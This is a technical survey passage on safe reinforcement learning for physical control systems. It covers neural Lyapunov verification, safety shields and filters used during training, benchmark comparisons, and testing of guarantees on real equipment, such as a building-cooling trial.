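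A finer grid shrinks this gap slowly. The gap's radius is about the square root of the grid spacing, so making the radius ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many points. If the program uses the local slope, which is smaller near zero, the gap shrinks to 0.03 with the same grid, but no grid, however fine, removes it completely.

As with finite models, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, a plant with six variables needs 100⁶, or 10¹², points. At a million checks per second, that takes about 12 days. With twelve variables, it would take about 30 billion years.

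### The last stretch to the target

The Lyapunov function V and its change are both zero at the target. Any verifier with a fixed margin of error therefore fails close to the target, so the proof needs a separate argument there.

The engineer can settle for proving that the plant gets close to the target and stays there. In the example, V falls by at least 0.0042 per step outside the gap, so the plant must enter the gap within 233 steps, though it actually needs at most three. By the same bounds, V can rise by at most 0.015 in one step inside the gap, so after that the plant never gets further than 0.2 from the target.

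Li and colleagues prove a similar theorem for continuous-time plants. If V decreases wherever it is between c₁ and c₂, and the plant can't leave the training region while V ≤ c₂, then from any start with V ≤ c₂ the plant reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic stability, but it is enough for many machines.

To prove convergence to the target itself, the engineer can approximate a smooth plant as linear near the target, use linear algebra to find a quadratic Lyapunov function, and bound the neglected part to find how far from the target that function still works. For x⁺ = 0.5x + x², the neglected part x² is at most 0.2|x| when |x| ≤ 0.2, so |x| shrinks by at least 30% per step there. If this small region contains the gap left by the verifier, the verifier's result and this local argument together prove convergence.

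Neither argument can show convergence to the target if the plant doesn't rest there. Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods, including the well-known *Neural Lyapunov Control* of Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), make unsound claims of convergence because their controllers need not output the action that holds the plant at the target. On the pendulum, adding a constant torque of 0.01 newton metres to the hand-written policy makes the rod settle about 0.1 degrees from upright. This offset hardly matters in practice, but it makes the theorem false. Li and colleagues avoid the fault by building the network so that its output at the target is always the holding action.

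A persistent disturbance makes exact convergence impossible. If the plant is x⁺ = 0.5x + d and d can be up to 0.1 in size, |x| is certain to decrease only while it is above 0.2. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train V and the policy to handle such disturbances. They require V to decrease whenever the state is outside a small ball around the target, even under the worst disturbance allowed. This guarantees that the plant ends up near the target and stays there, provided the disturbance never exceeds its assumed limit.

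### Replacing the grid with boxes

A uniform grid wastes most of its points on regions where V falls steeply. Branch-and-bound verifiers use boxes of different sizes and compute an upper bound on the change of V over each box. If the bound is negative, V decreases everywhere in the box, and the box needs no further checking. Otherwise, the verifier looks for a counterexample or splits the box and tries again.

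In the example, suppose x lies between a and b, both positive. The next value of V is at most 0.25b² and the present value is at least a², so if b is less than 2a, V falls at the next step from every x in the interval. Repeated halving can cover everything from |x| = 0.001 to 1 with 40 intervals. The uniform grid, with its single slope limit of 1.5, would need about two million points to cover the same range.

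Neural networks make it harder to compute a tight limit. The verifier α,β-CROWN encloses each neuron's curve between straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) covers its use in control. Li and colleagues extended the verifier to continuous-time stability proofs. On one two-variable oscillator, their version finished in 4 seconds, while the older general-purpose solver dReal took almost 11 hours.

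Yarbrough and colleagues simplify the problem by building V from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and is linear on each of them. Its lowest value on a piece is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so only the plant's own equations still need to be bounded.

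Their program checks the pieces in parallel and returns a counterexample from each one that fails. It returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds for an early candidate on a three-variable plant, while the competing verifiers stopped after finding one. It checked a finished candidate for a two-joint robot arm in 143 seconds, while two leading verifiers ran out of time after an hour.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a V of this kind is co-NP-complete, so better software can't remove the difficulty altogether. One bad state is enough to refute a candidate V, but every known method for ruling out all bad states takes exponential time in the worst case.

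### The largest plants verified so far

The table compares recent results. Except for the last row, every plant has a neural controller.

| Source | Plant | State variables | What the result establishes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Arrival near the target | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Only that the plant never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
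| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but over a million simulated runs converged | not reported |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm with bounded disturbances | 8 | Arrival near the target | not compared |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint robot arm | 4 | V falls in a box, except within 10⁻⁶ of the target | 53 minutes, including training V |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic model without a controller | 10 | V falls in a box, except within 10⁻⁶ of the target | 77 seconds, including training V |

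The number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty. The ten-variable epidemic model took far less time than the four-variable arm, and its V had 107 pieces, while the arm's had 3,010. The proof for the arm also covers only angles within 22.5 degrees of the target and speeds up to about 0.4 radians per second.

For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified only that V falls throughout a very thin band around the set V ≤ 0.2. The plant therefore can't leave the set, but it could circle inside it forever. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found states where V rises. These states rule out a proof with this V, but the controller may still be stable, since another V might fall there.

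*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting exactly verified neural Lyapunov functions for systems with six to twelve state variables. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers model time. In discrete time, the verifier compares V at two successive states, whereas in continuous time it must bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's velocity, which is harder to do tightly.

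A stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses as its plant model a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of a planar quadrotor. This suits the verifiers, but a proof about the network covers the original equations only if there is also a bound on the difference between the two.

So researchers can verify systems with at most about twelve states, and a walking robot with 18 motorised joints has at least 36. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) likewise find that the best solvers for neural controllers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

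### Random disturbances and limited data

If disturbances are random and unbounded, V can't be guaranteed to fall at every step, so the usual requirement is that it falls on average. Suppose each step multiplies x by either 0.5 or 1.3, with equal probability. The average of x² then falls by 3% per step, although x grows in half of all steps. Engineers call a plant mean-square stable if the average squared distance from the target goes to zero.

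Requiring V to fall only on average is weaker than ordinary stability because the sets V ≤ c are no longer invariant, so the state can leave them. If V falls on average everywhere, a standard theorem says the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. With V = 1 at the start and a forbidden region at V = 10, the plant could still enter that region in up to 10% of runs. If the random pushes don't fade near the target, the average distance from the target never reaches zero.

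Testing only a finite number of runs also weakens the guarantee. In the twelve-variable test, more than a million random starts all converged, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three starts in a million fail. This bound applies only to starts drawn the same way in the same simulator. A disturbance may push the real machine into the rare states from which the controller fails.

Han and colleagues try to prove mean-square stability from recorded runs without a model. Let c(s) be the squared distance of state s from the target, capped at a maximum c̄, and let L be a candidate Lyapunov function that never exceeds α₂c. Their test takes M runs of T steps each and averages

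L(next state) − L(present state) + α₃c(present state).

If the average is at most −ε and the runs are long enough, the theorem promises stability with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −2M (ε − 2b₁Tᵖ⁻¹)² / b₂² ),

where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄. The exponent p, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the plant settles into its long-run behaviour. More runs and longer runs both raise the stated confidence, but someone has to know p, which is hard without a model.

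A more serious problem is that the theorem's two conditions can't both hold. Within a run, the changes in L add up to its last value minus its first, which can't be lower than −α₂c̄. The average can therefore reach −ε only if T is at most α₂c̄/ε. But "long enough" means that T is at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1 − p)), which is always more than (α₂ + α₃)c̄/ε.

The published settings are c̄ = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and α₃ = 0.005, and α₂ must be at least 0.01. With α₂ = 0.01, a run would have to last at most 100,000 steps to meet one condition and more than 150,000 to meet the other, so no run length can meet both. A larger α₂ raises both limits but doesn't remove the contradiction. The runs in the experiment had 250 steps.

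The theorem as stated therefore never applies, but the training method may still be useful. On a simulated cart-pole, the controller it trained settled from the starting positions shown, while one trained with the standard REINFORCE algorithm left the cart away from its target and the pole swinging. The experiment was small and did not measure the probability of stability.

### How a sign error undid a stability proof

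The 2015 scheme of Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha, introduced at the start, was more ambitious than any of these methods because it was meant to keep the plant stable while a policy network and a critic learned online, with no verifier. Its proof used the optimal value function V as the Lyapunov function.

For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, suppose the policy adds an amount w to the optimal action. V then changes at the rate

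dV/dt = −(cost rate of the optimal policy) + ∇V·g w.

Part of w comes from the network's error and is unknown. To outweigh it, the scheme subtracts the robustifying term K‖x‖²/(A + ‖x‖²) from every entry of the action. This helps only where ∇V·g is positive, and it makes V rise where ∇V·g is negative.

Osinenko and colleagues point out that this is hard to see in the proof, which replaces ∇V·g with a bound on its size but keeps the minus sign in front. However, |z| ≤ M implies only that −z ≤ M, not that −z ≤ −M. They trace the idea of the robustifying term to adaptive control, where a similar term, −Kx, changes sign with x and so always pushes towards zero. The robustifying term instead depends only on the distance ‖x‖, so it pushes the same way from both sides of the target.

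The plant in their counterexample is dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + u, with cost rate x₂² + u². With the robustifying term added to the optimal policy u = −x₂, the value function V = x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate

dV/dt = −2x₂² − 2x₂ K‖x‖² / (A + ‖x‖²).

When K = 3, A = 1, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the first part is −2 and the second is +3, so the supposed Lyapunov function rises at a rate of 1.

The rate changes sign where x₂² + 3x₂ + 1 = 0, at x₂ ≈ −2.62 and x₂ ≈ −0.38, the ends of the interval given earlier. The note's wider interval, which reaches zero, is right only away from x₁ = 0. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.1, for example, V rises at a rate of 0.28.

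Of the two false rest points, the one at x₁ ≈ −2.62 is stable. A plant released at rest from x₁ = −1 drifts towards it and stays there, while V grows from 1 to about 6.9. With A = 1, these rest points appear once K reaches 2, and the scheme requires a large K when the assumed bounds on the network's errors are large.

Osinenko and colleagues see no simple fix. Reversing the term where ∇V·g is negative would require knowing the gradient of the true value function, which the critic is still learning. A large enough correction could also outweigh the learned policy.

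They found a second, less severe flaw in the analysis of the critic. The original proof treats an error term as zero for every action, but that term is zero only under the optimal policy. They prove a corrected result for the critic, but it assumes that the plant is already stable.

No reply or correction has appeared among the preprints on this subject, although the original journal may have published one. The counterexample is short enough to check by hand. Osinenko and colleagues name seven later papers inspired by the scheme, and anyone relying on one of them should check whether its proof contains the same step.

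## Training with the safeguard in place

A safeguard that is active during training changes the data the policy learns from. When it alters an unsafe action, the reward results from the altered action rather than the one the policy proposed. The engineer has to decide how the safeguard alters unsafe actions and what the learner records afterwards. A bad choice can ruin the training even if no safety violations occur.

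### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep unsafe actions from reaching the plant. Masking removes them before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose, then swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. Projection also lets the policy choose, but swaps an unsafe action for the safe action closest to it.

In the earlier barrier-function example, dx/dt = u and the limit at x = 0.9 was u ≤ 0.2. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the policy proposes 1, projection sends 0.2 to the plant. Replacement sends either a random action between −1 and 0.2 or the fallback controller's action. Masking would have prevented the policy from proposing 1.

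Masking is easiest when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. The program sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy would brake with probability 50%, hold with 30% and accelerate with 20%, and accelerating is forbidden, the probabilities become 62.5% for braking and 37.5% for holding. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that PPO and deep Q-learning (DQN) have masked versions that take the list of forbidden actions as an extra input. In Q-learning, the mask must also apply to the next state, so that the learner considers only safe actions when it looks for the best value there. The drawback of masking is that the safeguard has to check every action at every step.

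Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the policy's whole output range to fit within the safe range, but their formula works only if the safe range has the same centre as the full one. In the example, this limits actions to between −0.2 and 0.2, so the plant can no longer move away quickly from the limit.

Replacing unsafe actions works with any algorithm and with discrete or continuous actions, and it needs only one safe action per step. Choosing the replacement at random spreads exploration over all the safe actions, but the program has to identify them all. Using a fallback controller avoids that calculation and is often the only option when time is short.

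Projection suits continuous actions better than a list of separate manoeuvres, which may have no sensible measure of distance. It is the natural choice for an engineer who already has a barrier function or a predictive filter. However, it concentrates actions at the boundary. If the policy in the example explores evenly between −1 and 1, 40% of its proposals reach the plant as exactly 0.2. Krasowski and colleagues also found that small rounding errors could leave the projection without a solution, so it still needed a fallback. Actions on the boundary also often left few safe actions for the next step.

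### What to record after an intervention

The learner stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The table shows the four ways to fill in this record after an intervention, using a proposed action of 1, an executed action of 0.2 and a reward r from the plant.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1 | r |
| Proposed action with penalty | 1 | r minus a penalty |
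| Executed action | 0.2 | r |
| Both | 1, and separately 0.2 | r minus a penalty, and r |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the executed action, because otherwise the learner associates it with an action that never happened. Alternatively, one can treat the safeguard as part of the plant. Proposing 1 at x = 0.9 then has the same effect as executing 0.2, and the learner can learn this along with the rest of the plant's behavior.

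This second view is enough for Q-learning. Krasowski and colleagues report that Gros, Zanon and Bemporad showed in 2020 that Q-learning needs no change under projection if it records the proposed action. The critic learns that every proposal above 0.2 is worth the same as 0.2, so the best proposal leads to the best safe action.

For policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly in the direction of higher reward, they argue that the gradient has to include the projection. Suppose a critic values executed actions, and the value rises with u all the way to 1. The policy proposes 0.5, but the projection caps the action at 0.2, so the plant receives 0.2. The critic's slope at 0.2 is positive, so the learner raises the proposal. The plant still receives 0.2, and the learner raises the proposal again. The correct calculation multiplies the critic's slope by the slope of the projection, which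 is 1 for proposals below 0.2 and 0 for proposals above it, so the useless update disappears.

A zero update also doesn't push the policy back toward the safe range, but a penalty that grows with the distance between the two actions does. Krasowski and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a penalty is enough without correcting the gradient.

Training PPO on executed actions raises a different problem. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so its data should come from the current policy, but the safeguard may substitute an action that this policy would almost never have chosen. Off-policy algorithms such as DQN, TD3 and SAC can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, so executed actions should suit them better.

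### The benchmark on two small plants

Krasowski and colleagues tested these choices on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms (DQN, TD3, SAC, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions) with ten random seeds per configuration. Training took 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All the safeguards used the same invariant set, so differences between their results come from how they altered actions and what the learner recorded.

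No safeguarded run violated the limits. Without a safeguard, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC still had violation rates of 94 to 96% on the quadrotor after training, while discrete PPO had no violations.

The methods differed little on the pendulum. Its motor was about three times as strong as gravity's maximum pull, so it could hold the rod at any angle, and most trained policies rarely needed the safeguard. The quadrotor results vary more. The table gives the mean reward over 30 test episodes, with the share of steps on which the safeguard intervened in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better. The paper's formula gives only positive rewards, so its results must use a shifted scale. All these policies learned from their proposed actions, and the safeguard substituted random safe actions when it intervened.

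| Algorithm | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |

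Without a penalty, replacement beat projection for every algorithm except continuous PPO, and it intervened on 8% of steps on average, compared with 37% for projection. Masking produced the best TD3 policy, at −0.16, but one of the worst continuous PPO policies, at −0.43.

A constant penalty for each intervention helped on average, but TD3 and SAC barely changed. For discrete PPO with projection, the reward rose from −0.34 to −0.24 and interventions fell from 46% to 2%. The penalty had a larger effect when a fallback controller supplied the replacements. Interventions then fell from about 20% to 4% on average, and the rewards came close to those of random replacement. Many of the smaller differences in the table are within the spread between test episodes.

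Crediting the executed action instead of the proposed one clearly hurt PPO. With discrete actions and replacement, its reward dropped from −0.13 to −0.42, and the safeguard intervened on 82% of steps instead of 2%. For TD3, SAC and DQN, the choice changed the reward by at most 0.04. Krasowski and colleagues describe crediting the executed action as helpful with projection and harmful with replacement. In the final tests, the algorithm mattered more than the safeguard method, since PPO did worse with both methods. They recommend using the penalty where possible and crediting the executed action only with off-policy algorithms, which fits these results.

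Two small tasks are limited evidence. In both, the policy has to keep the plant near a target inside the safe set, so the safeguard does part of the policy's task. A racing car, by contrast, gets the most reward near the limit of what is safe, where a safeguard and a policy are more likely to conflict. The simulated plants also matched the safeguard's assumptions, so the absence of violations does not show how the safeguard would perform if its model were wrong.

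The plants have only two and six state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues say that one step of their safety check requires too much computation for larger plants. They expect the results to apply to complex machines because engineers often describe these with small models plus a disturbance. This argument is reasonable for the safety check, but the policy still has to learn on the full machine.

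### When a safeguard costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a safeguard need not limit how good a policy can become, though many researchers assume it does. Their theorem requires a perfect filter, which passes every action that is certain to keep the plant in the largest possible invariant set and replaces any other action with one that is certain to keep it there.

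The filter makes any policy's behaviour safe, so no filtered policy can score higher than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the best score with the filter equals the best score of any safe policy. This holds even if the filter replaces unsafe actions with poor ones, because it never replaces the best safe policy's actions.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts inside the invariant set, that rewards are bounded, and that the plant, reward and filter don't change over time. If a learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems of this kind, it also converges with the filter. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for other algorithms or establish how fast any algorithm learns.

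Training can still converge when the filter is too strict, but only to the best policy the filter permits. For example, the drone whose shield allowed no risk took a long detour.

The theorem doesn't cover a filter that changes during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly says that a shield's corrections must stay fixed for the usual convergence results to apply. Yet it also suggests tightening or relaxing the risk threshold as the policy improves, and those results don't apply until the threshold stops changing. If a shield keeps a running total of past risk, the policy's state must include that total. Otherwise, the same proposed action can have different effects in the same observed state.

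In theory, penalizing a policy for interventions does no harm if the filter is perfect, because the best safe policy never triggers an intervention. During training, however, the policy adds random variation to its actions. Near the safety boundary, some of the resulting actions will be unsafe and trigger the filter, so a large penalty can push the policy away from the best actions.

### Does a safeguard speed up learning?

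Oh and colleagues also tested two filters on a simulated two-wheeled car, using SAC and five random seeds. One filter used a learned estimate of safety. The other, as in model predictive shielding, simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback, with a safe stop as the end state. The simulation-based filter allowed no violations, while the learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or a standard constrained method.

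In one task, the car earned reward by driving fast around a circle inside a walled square. It learned substantially faster with the simulating filter and ended with a higher return than with unfiltered SAC. In the other task, the car drove to a goal among pillars, and the filter made little difference to training speed or final return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the direct route to the goal often avoided the obstacles, so the filter had few bad attempts to remove. The unfiltered runs also ended an episode at the first violation, so some of the gain in the circle task may come from longer episodes.

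In *Learning When to Act* (2026), policies choose an action and the time until the next one. Longer intervals are better because they need less communication. The safeguard, which the paper calls run-time assurance, can override the policy and adds a penalty when it does. When the researchers removed both the override and the penalty, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. One measure of the size of the state also doubled on the cart-pole and tripled on the quadrotor. Since they removed both parts together, the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

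Safeguards may also slow learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a restrictive shield can keep a policy from finding good routes, and that a policy may learn its task better after seeing some failures. Krasowski and colleagues, however, found that safeguarded training started from higher rewards and converged about as fast as unguarded training or faster. On balance, these experiments suggest that safeguards speed up learning, most clearly where ordinary exploration would often end in a crash, but all of them were simulations with fairly permissive safeguards.

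### Policies that depend on the safeguard

A policy trained with a shield can learn quickly but be dangerous once the shield is removed. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained deep Q-learning policies on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during learning in every case. But in most experiments, the policies trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than policies that had never had one.

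The likely reason is that an unshielded policy loses reward when it crashes, and so learns to avoid crashing. The shield prevents those crashes, so a policy trained with it may rate a blocked action as highly as any other. The researchers tried to correct this with informed shields, which gave the learner a negative reward for each blocked action, but this did not reliably solve the problem. They concluded that the shield is still needed after training.

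Penalties therefore reduced interventions in the quadrotor benchmark but did not make the Snake policies safe without a safeguard. These results are compatible because the quadrotor benchmark tested the policy together with its safeguard. The Pong policy trained under the Blocker also kept attempting forbidden moves during training, despite the penalties.

To separate the safeguard's effect on training from its effect when the policy is run, a researcher has to train policies with and without it, then test each policy under both conditions. Because training runs differ by chance, each setup has to be trained many times. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) covers 880 trained policies, with ten random seeds for each combination of settings.

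An engineer who keeps the safeguard on permanently can accept a policy that depends on it to some extent. Oh and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with the same filter used in training and in deployment. Adding a filter only after training is more likely to hurt performance. They cite earlier work in which policies unaware of the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the plant switched back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's.

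### Choosing replacements that help the task

Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one can still hinder the task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticise random replacements and fixed fallbacks in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* because neither is chosen for its effect on the rest of the task. A robot whose route is blocked may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or stay there permanently. Alshiekh and colleagues had earlier let the policy submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield took the highest-ranked safe one, but the policy may have ranked them without accounting for the shield.

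Jin and colleagues instead include the shield when planning. Their method applies to plants with finitely many states and actions, and uses a model of the plant and a table Q of learned action values.

1. Check whether the learned policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it does, follow it.
2. If it doesn't, copy the part of the table that covers the states reachable within N + 1 steps.
3. Simulate many moves from these states. Whenever a simulated action is unsafe, let the shield replace it, and update the copied table with the resulting reward.
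4. Choose an action from the updated copy. The shield checks it once more before it reaches the plant.

If the shield's own model is right, a poor simulation can lower the reward but cannot make the robot unsafe, because the last step always includes the shield. The copied values converge to the best possible under the shield if the reward model is complete, the environment doesn't change, the planning settings are suitable and N is large enough to cover every state the robot could reach. A small N saves computation but may lead the robot into a dead end.

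In grid worlds, Jin and colleagues found that even short horizons could be enough to identify the best path. The method also worked without further training when the test environment differed from the training environment. But it has to simulate many moves before each replacement, and to use it on a machine that moves continuously, engineers would first have to divide the states and actions into a finite set.

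### Signs of trouble in a training log

The log should contain both the proposed and the executed action for every step, whichever one the learner uses. An untrained policy triggers many interventions, but the intervention rate should fall as the policy learns. If the rate stays high, the learner may be storing the wrong action, as PPO did in the quadrotor benchmark. The reward alone can hide a high intervention rate. For example, SAC with projection scored a respectable −0.20 while the safeguard changed about half of its actions.

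Comparing the full system's score with that of the fallback controller alone helps show how much the learned policy contributes. In one variant in *Learning When to Act*, the policy could not choose its own intervals, and the safeguard intervened on 80.6% of steps on the pendulum. That system was little more than a linear-quadratic regulator, and the learned policy contributed almost nothing.

Masking leaves no interventions to count, but when the policy chooses from a list of actions, the program can log how much probability it would give to forbidden actions without the mask. If this number stays high or starts rising again, the policy is relying on the mask.

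Actions clustered at the boundary are harder to interpret, because a good policy may also spend much of its time there. For example, the fastest safe way to approach a wall is to brake at the last possible moment. The actions the policy proposes before projection help to show whether there is a problem. If they lie close to the limit, the policy has probably learned where the limit is. If they lie far beyond it and keep moving outwards, the gradient is probably computed without the projection, and the engineer should include the projection in the gradient or add a penalty that grows with the distance beyond the limit.

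A policy's dependence on the safeguard shows up only when the safeguard is off, so the engineer should regularly run test episodes without it in a simulator. If the reward collapses or safety violations appear, the safeguard has to stay on after training. A wrong sensor reading or a late calculation in the safeguard can then make the whole controller fail, because the policy has never learned to keep the plant safe by itself.

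## Testing the guarantee on real equipment

A proof that a safeguard works applies to a model of the machine. If the real machine breaks a limit even though the proof is correct, one of the proof's assumptions was false, and an engineer with good records can often identify which one. The engineer needs the measured state and exact time of every step, as well as the proposed and executed actions, which a training log should already contain.

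### How guarantees fail in practice

| What goes wrong | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|
| Disturbance larger than assumed | Predicted and measured next states that differ by more than the stated bound |
| Delay | A response of the right shape that starts late, or a steady oscillation |
| Coarse sampling | Violations that only a faster recorder catches, between the controller's own samples |
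| Saturated actuator | A command stuck at its maximum while the error grows |
| Wrong state estimate | Two sensors that should agree and slowly drift apart |
| Optimisation without a solution | Error codes from the solver, and sudden jumps to the fallback's action |
| Software that differs from the proved design | Different actions when the engineer feeds the recorded inputs to a reference version |
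| Plant kept safe but idle | No violations, but many interventions and no progress |

A delay is easy to mistake for weak brakes, because both lengthen the stop. Suppose the braking car is moving at 20.2 m/s with exactly the 40.8 m it needs to stop. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the car travels another 4 m before it starts to slow, and it hits the wall at about 6.4 m/s. Brakes 9% weaker than assumed would lengthen the stop by the same 4 m. The speed record shows which fault occurred, because a delay keeps the speed constant for 0.2 seconds before it falls at the full rate, while weak brakes start slowing the car on time but at a lower rate.

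Delay can also destroy stability. For the plant x⁺ = x + u, the controller u = −x removes the whole error in one step. If each reading arrives one step late, an error of 1 cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. With u = −1.2x and the same delay, the swings grow, although the controller would settle the plant without the delay.

Saturation limits the states from which a plant can recover. If the action u in x⁺ = 2x + u can't exceed 1 in size, a state that starts at 1.1 grows to 1.2, 1.4 and then 1.8 even with full correction. A proof that ignores the limit would wrongly imply that the plant can recover from any state.

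Detecting a sensor fault requires a second source of information. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compares two thermometers in a cooling plant, one at a chiller's outlet and one in the shared supply pipe. With a single chiller running, the readings should have agreed almost exactly, but they drifted apart, and at one point a recalibration made them jump. During the same trial, engineers several times changed the program that turned the learned actions into equipment commands. Anyone who had proved the original program correct would have had to check it again after each change.

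*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests giving sensor and actuator faults a probability in the shield's model, because assuming they never happen is too optimistic and assuming they always happen leaves no useful shield.

### Checking the model against records

A hard guarantee needs a model that covers all safety-relevant behaviour of the plant, which Krasowski and colleagues call a conformant model. Conformance checking tests this on recorded data:

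1. Take a recorded state, widen it by the possible sensor error, and look up the actions that the plant then executed.
2. Compute every state that the model could reach with these actions and any disturbance within the stated bounds.
3. Widen this set by the sensor error too, and check that it contains the state recorded at the end.
4. Repeat with windows of different lengths and under all the conditions in which the machine will work.

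A long window can reveal a persistent model error that a short one misses. Suppose the car's model allows an error of 0.3 m/s² in the acceleration, and the speedometer is accurate to 0.1 m/s. The controller commands 2 m/s², but an unmodelled slope reduces the actual acceleration to 1.5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the model allows any measured change in speed between −0.03 and 0.43 m/s, so the true change of 0.15 m/s raises no alarm. After three seconds, it allows 4.9 to 7.1 m/s. The true change is 4.5 m/s, which sensor error could raise to at most 4.7 m/s, so the check detects the problem. Short windows are still necessary because the wider range allowed over a long window can hide a brief shock.

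One state outside the range is enough to refute the model. The engineer can widen the disturbance bounds until the range includes that state, but then has to recompute the invariant set, which usually shrinks.

Bounds that only just cover the recorded errors are too tight. If past and future errors are drawn independently from the same distribution, the next error exceeds the largest of n recorded ones with probability about 1/(n + 1). With 999 recorded errors this is one in a thousand, and a controller that acts ten times a second takes a thousand steps in under two minutes. A monitor like Fulton and Platzer's is therefore still useful after the initial check, because it keeps comparing the model with the plant during operation.

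### What a clean test supports

Suppose that each test run fails independently with probability p. The chance of 300 clean runs is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a controller completes 300 runs without a failure, the test shows only that its failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

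The runs must be independent and resemble later use. If a car makes 300 stops on one dry afternoon, the engineer learns almost nothing about how it stops on wet roads. Testing several policies and picking one that passes can also make the result misleading. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 63%, so the policy it picks needs to be tested again on new runs.

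For a plant that runs continuously, the engineer counts hours instead. If failures occur at a constant rate, T hours without a failure again give 95% confidence that the mean time between failures is more than about T/3. A run in which the safeguard never had to act doesn't test it, so someone has to deliberately create conditions that trigger it.

### Cooling two buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran their trial at a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the learned agent chose 12 settings, such as target temperatures and which machines to run. It sampled 100,000 combinations that obeyed 59 fixed rules, then discarded those that its networks predicted would break any of 24 limits on later measurements. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy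 use, allowing for uncertainty.

Ordinary controllers were still responsible for reaching each target. The building's own system checked every action and could change it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that if the agent found no safe action, it handed control back to the existing rule-based controller. That controller also ran the plant on alternate days for comparison, so the fallback was in regular use.

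Each test lasted three months, and the agent saved 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. It stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the team had to revise them with Trane. The fixed rules also sometimes conflicted and permitted no action.

The trial had a tested fallback but no proof that measurements would stay within their limits, since that depended on the networks predicting correctly. It also gives little evidence about the stability of learned control, because the ordinary controllers kept the fast loops stable and the agent only changed their targets every five minutes.

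Sources disagree about whether Google's data centres count as an earlier case. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a reinforcement-learning system there that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to the data-centre one, which supports counting it. But an algorithm that predicts the results of many actions and picks the best is close to predictive control, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the method.

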